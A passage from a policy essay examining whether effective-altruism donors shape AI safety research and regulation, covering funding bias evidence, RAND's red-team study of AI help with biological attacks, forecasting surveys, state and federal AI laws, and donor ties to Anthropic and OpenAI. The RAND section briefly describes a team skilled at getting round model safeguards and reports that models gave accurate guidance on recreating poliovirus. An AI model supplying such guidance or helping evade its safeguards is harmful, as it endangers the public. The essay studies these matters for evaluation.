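In November 2026, Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted that AI safety gets the most emphasis at the moment, but told Agence France-Presse that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". Singer offers some support for this, citing a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. In it, 61 percent favoured using the movement's resources to relieve present suffering and 35 percent favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He adds that concern about AI has grown a lot since. Robinson's point is a fair answer to people who call the whole movement a doomsday cult, but it has little bearing on whether the movement's AI policy work is any good.

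### The case for a wider field

Some people share the concern about advanced AI but think the field working on it is too narrow. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that the push to protect advanced models from theft was not purely a cynical business calculation. But he wanted companies to test how normal use of AI affects social behaviour and children, and said he had seen very little of that from effective altruists.

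The policy writer Anton Leicht makes a more detailed argument about tactics in *The Flood* (2026). He expects a great deal of new money from employees of AI companies, and thinks Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups able to spend it, most of which think alike. His main example is the Great American AI Act, a nearly 300-page draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would turn the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, make them easier to enforce and give more money to CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. In return, federal law would override many state laws on AI development, which the AI industry has long wanted.

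Leicht thinks someone who cares about AI safety could reasonably support or oppose that bargain. Prominent safety groups rejected it outright, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht suggests two reasons for the rejection. The groups expect a better offer later, as the public becomes more worried about AI. They had also joined with unions, child safety campaigners and populists to defeat an earlier attempt to block state AI laws, and most of those allies would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on advanced models.

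He regards both choices as reasonable for any single organisation, but objects that almost the whole field has made them. A politician who wants to try a different bargain may therefore find no safety group willing to help and may face hostile advertisements. He wants donors to fund a mix of organisations that can work with different parties and candidates and represent a wider range of views.

Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. One bill is also a small sample. His remedy would broaden tactics more than funding, because many of the new groups would still depend on people who got rich from AI companies. It also addresses advocacy rather than research, so ten lobbying groups with different strategies could all cite the same few research reports.

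Coefficient Giving accepts part of the criticism about funding. After Good Ventures withdrew from several smaller causes in 2024, Coefficient Giving's staff acknowledged that relying so heavily on one donor was risky, especially for work on catastrophic risk. The money it directs from other donors more than doubled in 2025, according to its chief executive's letter. That makes grantees less vulnerable if the couple behind Good Ventures changes its mind. But it adds less variety than a reader might expect from that figure, because the same staff still recommend the grants.

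### Where the two sides part

The remaining disagreement is mostly about the effects of the funding. On research findings, defenders tend to ask whether a donor has ever told a researcher what to conclude, and they point to grantees who disagree with the funder. Critics pay more attention to who gets hired and whose grants get renewed. Most defenders would be satisfied if no donor had given such instructions, but hiring and renewals could still favour researchers who reach certain conclusions.

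The sides also disagree about whether work on catastrophic risk takes attention from other harms. Bremmer told VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, every other risk logically seems insignificant. Defenders can reply that grants for work on present harms have continued to grow, including Humanity AI's. But funding may be the wrong measure, because new donors can add money while a Senate committee has limited time, and a morning spent on rogue agents is unavailable for faulty welfare software.

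The last dispute is whether AI companies gain. Mowshowitz argues that the warnings can't be marketing or lobbying for favourable rules, because the companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and some of the most worried have resigned so they could speak. This is decent evidence against a coordinated advertising campaign but weaker evidence against lobbying, since a company could keep its staff quiet and still welcome a licence that its smaller rivals can't afford. Coefficient Giving's staff add that its grantees regularly propose rules that nearly all the leading companies oppose.

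The funder's investments complicate the matter. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and the couple's stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to direct any large return to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They can no longer profit personally from the stake, but they will have more money to give away if Anthropic does well.

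## Whether the funding shapes the findings

Donors' money could affect what officials read in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. Donors could press researchers to reach particular conclusions. Even if no donor has ever done so, researchers who expect to apply for money again could censor themselves, and donors' choices about whom to fund could affect which views reach officials.

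### What each kind of influence would look like

Direct pressure happens when a funder gets someone to change or drop a conclusion. It tends to leave traces, such as an email, a draft that differs from the published version, a grant that ends soon after an unwelcome report, or an angry former employee. In 2017 the Washington think tank New America fired Barry Lynn, whose programme had argued for tougher competition law. Public Affairs Council's *Do Big Donors Compromise Think Tanks?* (2017) relays a report that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a major donor to New America, had opposed those positions. New America denied that Google was behind the firing, and outsiders couldn't settle why it happened, even though the case was so public.

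Self-censorship is harder to detect because nobody has to ask for it. A researcher might soften a sentence or choose a safer topic, and the only trace might be a gap in what an organisation publishes. Researchers might speak more frankly in anonymous interviews or after moving to a secure job. Self-censorship should be strongest where one funder pays most of the budget and grants last only a year or two.

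A selection effect can occur without anyone changing their mind or hiding an opinion. Suppose a funder's applicants are evenly split on whether governments should license AI models. If the funder accepts 30 percent of those in favour and 10 percent of those opposed, three quarters of the people it funds will favour licensing. Their published views would stay the same after the grant, whereas pressure or self-censorship would change them. The best test would compare successful applicants with rejected ones, but funders don't normally publish the names of people they reject.

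### Evidence from medicine, energy and nuclear policy

The strongest evidence on whether sponsorship affects findings comes from medicine, because many studies there test similar products for different sponsors. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Cochrane, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, brought together 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

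The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that there was a bias those checks could not explain. A company might, for example, compare its drug with a weak rival, which would produce a favourable result without any error in the trial. Sponsored studies also had conclusions that agreed with their results less often than other studies did (a ratio of 0.83), so a reader who looks only at the conclusions may get a more favourable impression than the data support.

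University energy centres resemble think tanks in that they publish policy reports, often without peer review. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond et al., 2022) used a program to score how positive the wording was in about 1.17 million sentences from 26 centres' reports. Centres that depended heavily on fossil fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy, and were as positive about gas as the industry's own associations. Less dependent centres wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas.

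Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Comments on Almond et al*, reply that the program can't tell whether a sentence supports gas or renewables. Columbia University's energy policy centre, which was in the study, published their reply. The objection is reasonable, because a sentence like "Wind power could prevent a terrible disaster" supports wind power despite containing two very negative words. But random misreadings would blur the difference between the two groups of centres. To create a difference, the misreadings would have to vary systematically between the groups, which could happen if the groups wrote about different subjects. Even if the pattern is real, the companies may have chosen to fund centres that already favoured gas.

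The study closest to AI policy is about nuclear weapons. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) examined 45 leading foreign policy and defence think tanks. They found that effectively all of them took money from companies that help make nuclear weapons or governments that rely on them for security. They counted every NATO member as such a government, so a large Western think tank could hardly have avoided this funding. The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't provide an effect size like Cochrane's.

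Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants. Direct censorship seemed rare, but one researcher said a director had cancelled their project because the main funder objected. All but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. A former grant manager at a foreign ministry said recipients knew they might not get more money if they were "very disloyal".

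Egeland and Pelopidas thought the largest effect came earlier, when funders decided which people and questions to support. They did not try to interview a representative group, and some interviewees suggested other people to interview. The interviews are therefore good evidence that these effects occur, but they don't show how often.

### How far this applies to a foundation

The medical figures don't apply to Coefficient Giving. A company sells more of a drug if a trial's result is favourable, while a foundation earns nothing from a report's finding that AI is dangerous. Reviewers can also classify a trial's result as favourable or not, but a policy report might match its funder's view of the risk and differ on what to do about it.

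But a foundation's staff can still prefer one answer. People who have recommended hundreds of millions of dollars in grants to reduce a risk would look mistaken if the risk turned out to be tiny. The nuclear study is a better guide here, because many of the donors were governments that had nothing to sell but wanted support for a policy. Those governments were protecting policies they had already settled on, whereas a foundation that wants its money to do the most good should, in principle, want to know if it is wrong. But Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the known philanthropic money for AI safety, so a researcher who annoys it has fewer alternatives than an analyst who can turn to another government or defence company.

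Self-censorship and selection therefore seem likely to carry over, at least partly. The argument that funders exert direct pressure is weaker without a financial motive.

### RAND's research on biological attacks

Biological weapons are a standard example of catastrophic AI risk, because a language model might give an untrained person the knowledge to make one. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study using models from the summer of 2023, reported little or no such help. That result would be unwelcome to people who use the example.

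Researchers from RAND and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, played attackers in teams of three. There were four scenarios, including a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models. The twelve teams had seven weeks to write a plan. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility (B) and operational feasibility (O), and RAND combined the two as

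V = √(B × O)

where V is the plan's viability. A plan with scores of 9 and 1 would get a 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5, because an attack that fails on either count fails altogether.

Plans written with a language model averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 64 percent of the time. None of the plans was rated satisfactory.

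The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The published scores imply a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. An extra team of people skilled at getting round the models' safeguards produced the best plan, but RAND attributed its biological score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. Fewer assessors also scored that plan, and they did so without the discussion that usually lowered scores.

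The models' safeguards also complicate the result. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to searching the internet. Because the safeguards were partly working, the experiment did not directly measure what the models knew. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and advised people to keep monitoring them.

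RAND says it paid for the study with gifts from supporters and income from operations, but it names no donors. Such vagueness is common. Almond and colleagues found that only 23 percent of reports from the energy centres at MIT, Columbia and Stanford explicitly acknowledged their funding. Jeff Alstott's technology policy centre, which oversaw the portfolio that included the RAND study, later received money from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Donors linked to effective altruism may well have paid for some of the study, but RAND's statement doesn't establish this. If they did, the study is decent evidence that RAND could publish findings those donors would not have hoped for.

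Someone who had shared more alarming claims in the effective altruism movement's monthly newsletter posted the study on the movement's forum, saying it was important to draw attention to a negative finding.

RAND's later work presents the risk as more serious. Greg McKelvey of RAND co-wrote *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), which appeared in *Nature*. Brent and McKelvey (2025) went further in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, arguing that existing safety assessments underestimate the danger, partly because they count on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't learn from written instructions, as a barrier to making weapons. As a counterexample, they describe a Norwegian extremist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024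 and reported that all three gave accurate guidance on recreating poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

This doesn't contradict the earlier study. Mouton and colleagues tested whether a model gave attackers more help than the internet did, while Brent and McKelvey looked at whether models could give accurate guidance at all. A model could give accurate guidance and still add little to what a determined person could find online.

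Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven AI agents on specialised biological tools in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (June 2026). The agents could manage the first steps, which might reduce the expertise an attacker needs. RAND's web pages for this study and for Brent and McKelvey's paper name no funder. The growing concern fits the donors' outlook, but the models' great improvement since 2023 could also explain it. Repeating the 2024 experiment with current models and many more teams would help to separate the two explanations.

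### The Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make better predictions, has published several results that people worried about AI might find awkward. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one group of participants were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the other were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says the organisers hoped that discussion, teamwork and cash prizes would bring the groups together, but they mostly failed to agree.

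Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that the median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Even the lower figure means about 30 million expected deaths, so someone who accepted it could reasonably support a large AI safety programme. It may therefore be less unwelcome than it seems to a movement that treats AI as one of the greatest dangers.

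The institute later checked 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions, covering AI, climate change and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. On AI, the experts did better by one measure. According to Longterm Wiki, they had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to advances that then happened, against 9.7 percent from the superforecasters. So even the experts thought these advances were unlikely. The measure also favours anyone who gives high probabilities to everything, because it leaves out predicted advances that never happened.

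So far, the checks don't show which group to trust about extinction. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it plans to use questions that resolve by 2030 to test whether people who predict well over five to eight years also hold different views about existential risk.

In 2026 the institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, in which the median expert's date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That is much later than many people in AI safety expect. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. A looser definition would probably have produced an earlier date.

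The Stanford Review says Coefficient Giving provides most of the institute's money, but gives no figure or source. The claim covers the institute as a whole, so it doesn't establish who paid for the tournament or the survey. The Review also notes that the institute's senior advisers include Page Hedley, a leader of Guidelight, which is one of the nonprofits behind the July open letter. Hedley links the institute to the campaign for a slowdown, but a median date of 2050 did little to help that campaign.

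If the Review is right about the funding, these forecasts are better evidence of independence than RAND's study, because the institute would have much more to lose by annoying its main funder. They also depend less on staff judgement than an ordinary policy paper does. The institute chooses the questions and the participants, which can affect the answers, but it can't easily adjust a median after 169 people have submitted their forecasts.

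### Disagreement among grantees

Donors do not appear to control what grantees recommend, because grantees disagree on one of the main policy questions, whether to pause AI development. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, while the Institute for Progress generally wants technology to advance faster.

RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller take a third position. In a RAND podcast (2026), they compare AI development to running river rapids, where surviving is a large part of the aim. Mueller says governments have only a limited ability to influence technological progress and can't see very far ahead. They want the United States to prepare for instability and avoid a war with China, and they reject the idea that whoever builds AGI first will inevitably dominate the world. A pause would require control that they doubt governments have. It isn't clear who paid for their work,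 so it is stronger evidence that people within a funded organisation disagree than that funded projects do.

The differences over export controls are narrower. Khan and Flynn of CSET preferred chip controls aimed at particular users, while Grunewald and Fist were concerned with smugglers who evaded much broader restrictions. They disagree about how to design the controls, but all four accept that some are justified. A funded report that opposed controls altogether would be stronger evidence of independence.

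RAND's research can support either side of the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The 2024 experiment found that troubling answers from language models generally matched information already on the internet, which weakens the case for restricting similar models. But one of the three models that Brent and McKelvey questioned, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight, so its developer can't recall it if it proves dangerous. RAND has also helped to rate AI tools for biology. According to a RAND newsletter, it put 13 in the category of highest concern, and many of the riskiest are fully open source. RAND acknowledges in the newsletter that openness helps legitimate researchers as well as attackers, and the recommendations include safeguards and better risk assessment before release.

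Most of this disagreement is about remedies. Nearly all of these researchers accept that advanced AI could be dangerous enough for governments to prepare for it, and if funders select for any belief, it is probably that one. A funder could support people who constantly disagree about pauses and chip sales without supporting many who think the danger is exaggerated. Coefficient Giving says it has funded sceptics, and their work would be a better test of whether funding shapes findings if Coefficient Giving named them.

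### Suppressed findings

If a donor ended a grant over a conclusion, or a grantee withheld a report, that would be stronger evidence that funding shapes findings than any amount of agreement between them. Donors have publicly withdrawn funding in some cases, such as Good Ventures' exit from several smaller causes, but according to public accounts that exit was not a response to a particular finding.

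If a funder stopped supporting an organisation because of its findings, outsiders could easily miss it. Coefficient Giving's public list shows the grants it awarded but not the applications it refused. An organisation that gets no second grant may have finished the project, found another donor or not applied again. Researchers who felt that a funder had steered them would also have reason to keep quiet if they expected to apply again. Confidential interviews like those in the nuclear study, with current and former grantees and rejected applicants, would be more useful than public statements.

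Readers can't tell from published work how much went unpublished. Suppose grantees write 20 reports, five of which would displease the funder, and three of those five never appear. The public sees 17 reports, two of them unwelcome. It would see the same 17 if the grantees had written only those and published them all.

The results of RAND's experiment and the forecasting tournament would also have been unusually hard to suppress. RAND had published the design in 2023, before the final results, and 45 researchers had played the attackers. The tournament had 169 participants, many of whom would presumably have asked what happened to the results. A small think tank could drop a draft by two of its analysts without anyone outside noticing.

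The unwelcome findings are therefore fairly good evidence against the claim that organisations with ties to the movement publish only what suits it. They are much weaker evidence about whether researchers censor themselves in ordinary policy papers. They provide barely any evidence about a selection effect, because a funder that supports people who already share its concerns has little need to suppress their work.

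## Whether other harms are crowded out and whether AI companies gain

Critics say the research these donors fund could draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, or lead to rules that help the largest AI companies. Either could happen even if the donors never changed a finding.

### Whether warnings of extinction distract the public

The best experiments on distraction study ordinary people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so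 that they would differ only in subject.

The participants then rated possible outcomes. In the last experiment they rated separately whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely it was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants still thought more likely than existential ones.

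One result fit the critics' fear. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, which was larger, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily be chance. The data support Hoes's modest claim, made to the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

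Warnings of extinction may not move the public much. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that jobs, relationships and mental health are better subjects for raising public concern about AI.

These experiments are weak evidence about what officials do. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a committee that spends more time on one has less for the other. Officials may also hear about catastrophic risk from advisers and colleagues for months, whereas the participants read five headlines once. Officials respond to party leaders, companies and organised groups as well as to public opinion.

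The House of Lords has warned that fears of an apocalypse must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The article argues that neither extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the risks to poorer countries well.

### What governments put in their rules

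Laws and orders are better evidence of what governments paid attention to. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which RAND helped to draft, placed 150 requirements on federal bodies, according to *By the Numbers* (2023) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Only 23 of them (15 percent) were about safety standards, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and some of those 23 covered ordinary computer security. Another 21 were about hiring AI experts for the government, and civil rights was also among the largest subjects.

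*Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) lists only the tasks with a stated deliverable, with 27 in the section on safety and security and 28 in the sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy combined. Four of the 27 safety tasks were about labelling or detecting AI-generated content, which is mostly a present concern.

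The safety tasks were firmer, though. Stanford HAI found that 90 percent of the requirements in the safety section had fixed deadlines, compared with 64 percent for civil rights and 50 percent each for workers and privacy. Its earlier research found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out tasks with deadlines, or at least to do so in a way outsiders could verify. The safety section also made companies report to the government, while most of the civil rights tasks asked agencies to write guidance and reports. Part of the reason is probably that discrimination law already applied to employers and landlords who use AI, whereas no law required a company to tell the government about a dangerous model.

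The EU's AI Act has a similar balance. Its chapter on high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing, has 44 articles, while its chapter on general-purpose models has six, only some of which deal with systemic risk. The Act also bans some practices, including social scoring. But the duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, before most of those for high-risk uses.

American states have passed very few laws on catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts 27 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that affect private companies developing or using AI. The forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) classifies only two of them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Five are about chatbots, four about health, three about data privacy and two about employment.

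The bills that states considered in 2025 had a similar mix. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025), frontier models and AI safety together make up 8.3 percent of the total, compared with 21.3 percent for employment and high-risk or automated decisions.

Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, uses a broader definition and counts 159 state AI laws in 2025 and 109 more in 2026 by 1 July. Fourteen of the 2026 laws regulate companion chatbots, and at least six restrict health insurers' use of AI. Illinois was the only state about to join California and New York in having a full frontier safety law, and its version adds a requirement for yearly outside audits. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York laws.

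But Brennen also describes the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, one of the harms critics expected governments to neglect. In 2024 Colorado passed the leading law to provide such protection, and its legislators cut it back heavily in 2026. The timing doesn't establish that attention to catastrophic risk caused this, because laws on frontier models were also advancing slowly. Brennen thinks federal pressure on the states may have affected which laws they passed, and the Trump administration opposed state rules on frontier models too.

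Counting laws also gives a long, contested bill the same weight as a short disclosure rule. Two laws on frontier AI may have taken more of legislators' time than ten laws on other subjects. Records of committee hearings, staff assignments and agency budgets from before and after 2023 would be a better measure.

### Britain and the foundations

Critics have a better case in Britain. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk were about misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered a wide range of other issues, from elections to bias. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms, which is a reasonable position for a summit on global dangers.

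The British government gave its AI taskforce £100 million, then announced £10 million in early 2024 to help existing regulators prepare for AI. When it renamed the taskforce's successor the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Existing regulators had their own budgets and could still act on discrimination and privacy. But most of the new money went to an institute that concentrated on severe risks, which is roughly what critics mean by crowding out. The spending may also reflect the government's interest in national security and in working with the leading companies.

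Philanthropic funding is also unbalanced. In October 2025, ten foundations pledged $500 million over five years through Humanity AI, which covers subjects such as work, education and democracy. The yearly average of $100 million is roughly a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave in public AI safety grants in 2025. This comparison probably overstates the gap because it leaves out unions and civil rights groups that work on AI as part of broader work.

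A funding gap between two causes isn't evidence that one took money from the other. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to Timnit Gebru's research institute and $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies bias. The foundation may have decided on the grants before the statement, but Humanity AI's later pledge also suggests that foundations concerned with present harms did not lose interest.

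The evidence therefore counts against the claim that attention to catastrophic risk has generally displaced attention to other harms. It may still have done so inside particular institutions, most plausibly the British institute.

### Links with OpenAI and Anthropic

Critics who think AI companies gain from safety rules point first to the companies' ties to the movement's donors. The oldest large tie dates from 2017, when Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million, as Scribner notes. Open Philanthropy received no shares because OpenAI was then entirely a nonprofit, but it gained influence when its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board.

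When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that her brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Dario had also once been Karnofsky's roommate, according to The Standard. The conflict of interest remained after the disclosure, but readers could judge it for themselves.

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, remained a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety, for about three years after that. Their marriage gave him a clear financial interest in Anthropic during this time. He then left Open Philanthropy, and in early 2025 he joined Anthropic, where he works on its plans for managing risk. His financial interest doesn't show that Open Philanthropy's grants favoured Anthropic, but comparing its AI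 policy grants before and after 2021 would help to find out whether they did.

Some of the movement's main donors also invested in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first major funding round, worth $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. The Standard also lists Sam Bankman-Fried among the early investors. His companies put in about $500 million in 2022, but FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors. Amazon and Google have since invested billions of dollars, so Anthropic depends much less on the movement's donors than it did in its first year.

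Philanthropy funded by AI wealth may become a larger link than any of these. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects this wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, Stan reports, which Berger compared to four or five more Gates Foundations. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. If 2 percent went to AI safety, that would be $800 million a year, about twice Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants for 2025.

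Research groups that hope for some of this money have a reason to want the companies to do well. This gives them an incentive to support rules that cost the donors' companies little, or cost rival companies more, rather than strict rules in general. A rule that made advanced AI much less profitable would reduce the value of the shares and the donations that come from them.

### When a rule favours large companies

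Fixed compliance costs are a bigger burden for small companies, but a compute threshold can exempt most small companies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost around $139 million. If a yearly audit cost $2 million, it would add about 1.4 percent to the training cost of a company just over the threshold.

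So an audit alone is unlikely to keep out a competitor that can already afford to train such a model. SB 53 also puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But chips keep getting cheaper. If the same training run cost a quarter as much, the audit would add nearly 6 percent to its cost, and many more companies could afford to cross the computing threshold. Legislators who want to spare small companies would have to keep adjusting that threshold.

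A licence could do more harm to competition, because a company without one can't release its model at all. A regulator might take months to decide, and an established company could earn money from its existing models in the meantime. A licence could also rule out open-weight models if it required developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Companies that sell access through their own servers could easily meet that condition.

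Auditors can also gain from rules that require audits. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety faced criticism for his stake in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, while his centre's political arm was sponsoring a California bill that required audits. He gave up the stake, which removed his most direct financial interest. Any nonprofit that tests AI systems may still become more important if the law requires such tests.

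### SB 1047 and OpenAI's restructuring

The California bill, SB 1047, is difficult to reconcile with the view that the movement's policies are designed to help AI companies. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules.

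The Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored the bill with an economic justice organisation and Encode, a youth-led advocacy group. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, even though OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency the year before. He seems to have been more comfortable with regulation in general than with this bill.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could also be dangerous.

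Anthropic's position was less clear. It first asked for major changes, including limits on the state's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill is therefore good evidence that groups with ties to the movement will oppose OpenAI, Google and Meta, but only weak evidence that they will oppose Anthropic, the company their donors are closest to.

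The fight over OpenAI's restructuring has the same limitation. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. Encode filed a legal brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block the change. In April 2025 Page Hedley, a former OpenAI adviser, helped organise an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. OpenAI said in May that the nonprofit would keep control, and it carried out a revised plan that October.

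Encode took some risk by opposing OpenAI, which later served it with a subpoena. But The Stanford Review lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Encode's supporters, and Tallinn, the fund's main donor, had invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. No public evidence shows that this affected Encode's decision. Signing the brief is consistent with either a sincere objection to the restructuring or a wish to help Anthropic.

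### "Pacing the Frontier" and other shared positions

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's narrower replacement for SB 1047, shortly before it passed in 2025. Encode co-sponsored the bill. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published a framework, so the law added relatively little to what it already did, while placing similar duties on competitors. Anthropic may also have thought the law was good policy.

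The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which Encode and Hedley's nonprofit, Guidelight, supported, is harder to interpret. In it, AI company employees asked the government to slow down automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. Many of them probably owned shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. In September Dario Amodei published an essay with a similar argument, and The Stanford Review says the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company endorsed it within hours.

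The companies' support for regulation doesn't show whether they were worried about AI risk or saw a commercial advantage. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so without a rule they both race and get 2. Both would therefore welcome a government rule that slowed them equally.

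The payoffs could have this pattern because the companies fear losing control of AI, because they want to spend less on chips, or because a slowdown might protect their lead over newer competitors. A company would give stronger evidence that it fears losing control of AI if it accepted a binding limit that its rivals did not face, since it would then be choosing the payoff of 1.

The Stanford Review also says Anthropic ranks first among Jay Obernolte's campaign contributors for 2025–26 and second among Ted Lieu's. Both men introduced AI safety bills in July 2026. Such rankings usually combine money from a company's employees and its political committee, so they don't necessarily reflect a decision by the company. Companies also tend to give to legislators who already work on their industry. The donations are still a reason to check the two bills for provisions that would suit Anthropic.

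### Telling shared belief from shared interest

Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were both funding work on AI risk by 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so their investments can't explain why they first became concerned. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, but the investments could still affect which rules the donors, and the people they fund, prefer now.

A better test would be whether these groups support policies that are expensive for Anthropic in particular, such as a rule that stopped the company with the most capable model from training a larger one until others had caught up. If Anthropic were in the lead, groups funded by its investors would have a financial reason to object, even if they thought the rule would reduce the risk. Support from most of them would be good evidence that they act on their beliefs about risk rather than on financial interest.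 Opposition would be harder to interpret, because they might think it was a bad rule.

Researchers could also compare groups whose donors own shares in AI companies with groups whose donors do not. If 12 out of 20 groups of each kind supported licensing, there would be little evidence that the shares mattered. If 12 of the first kind and 4 of the second supported it, the shares might be responsible, or the donors with shares might have chosen groups that already favoured licensing.

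The stock market listings could help to separate those explanations. Employees and early investors will be able to sell their shares, and those who do will no longer lose money if a strict rule hurts the companies. If the organisations they fund then become noticeably tougher on Anthropic and OpenAI, financial interest will seem a more likely reason for their earlier restraint. If the organisations' positions stay the same, belief will be the more likely explanation, as long as they have mostly the same leaders and the danger from AI has not changed much.

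Private messages would be more direct evidence, especially if a donor had discussed how a proposed rule would affect a company's value. Lawsuits and congressional investigations sometimes make such messages public, but none made public so far shows a donor asking one of these organisations to support a rule because of its effect on a company's value.

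## How to assess the independence of an organisation or a report

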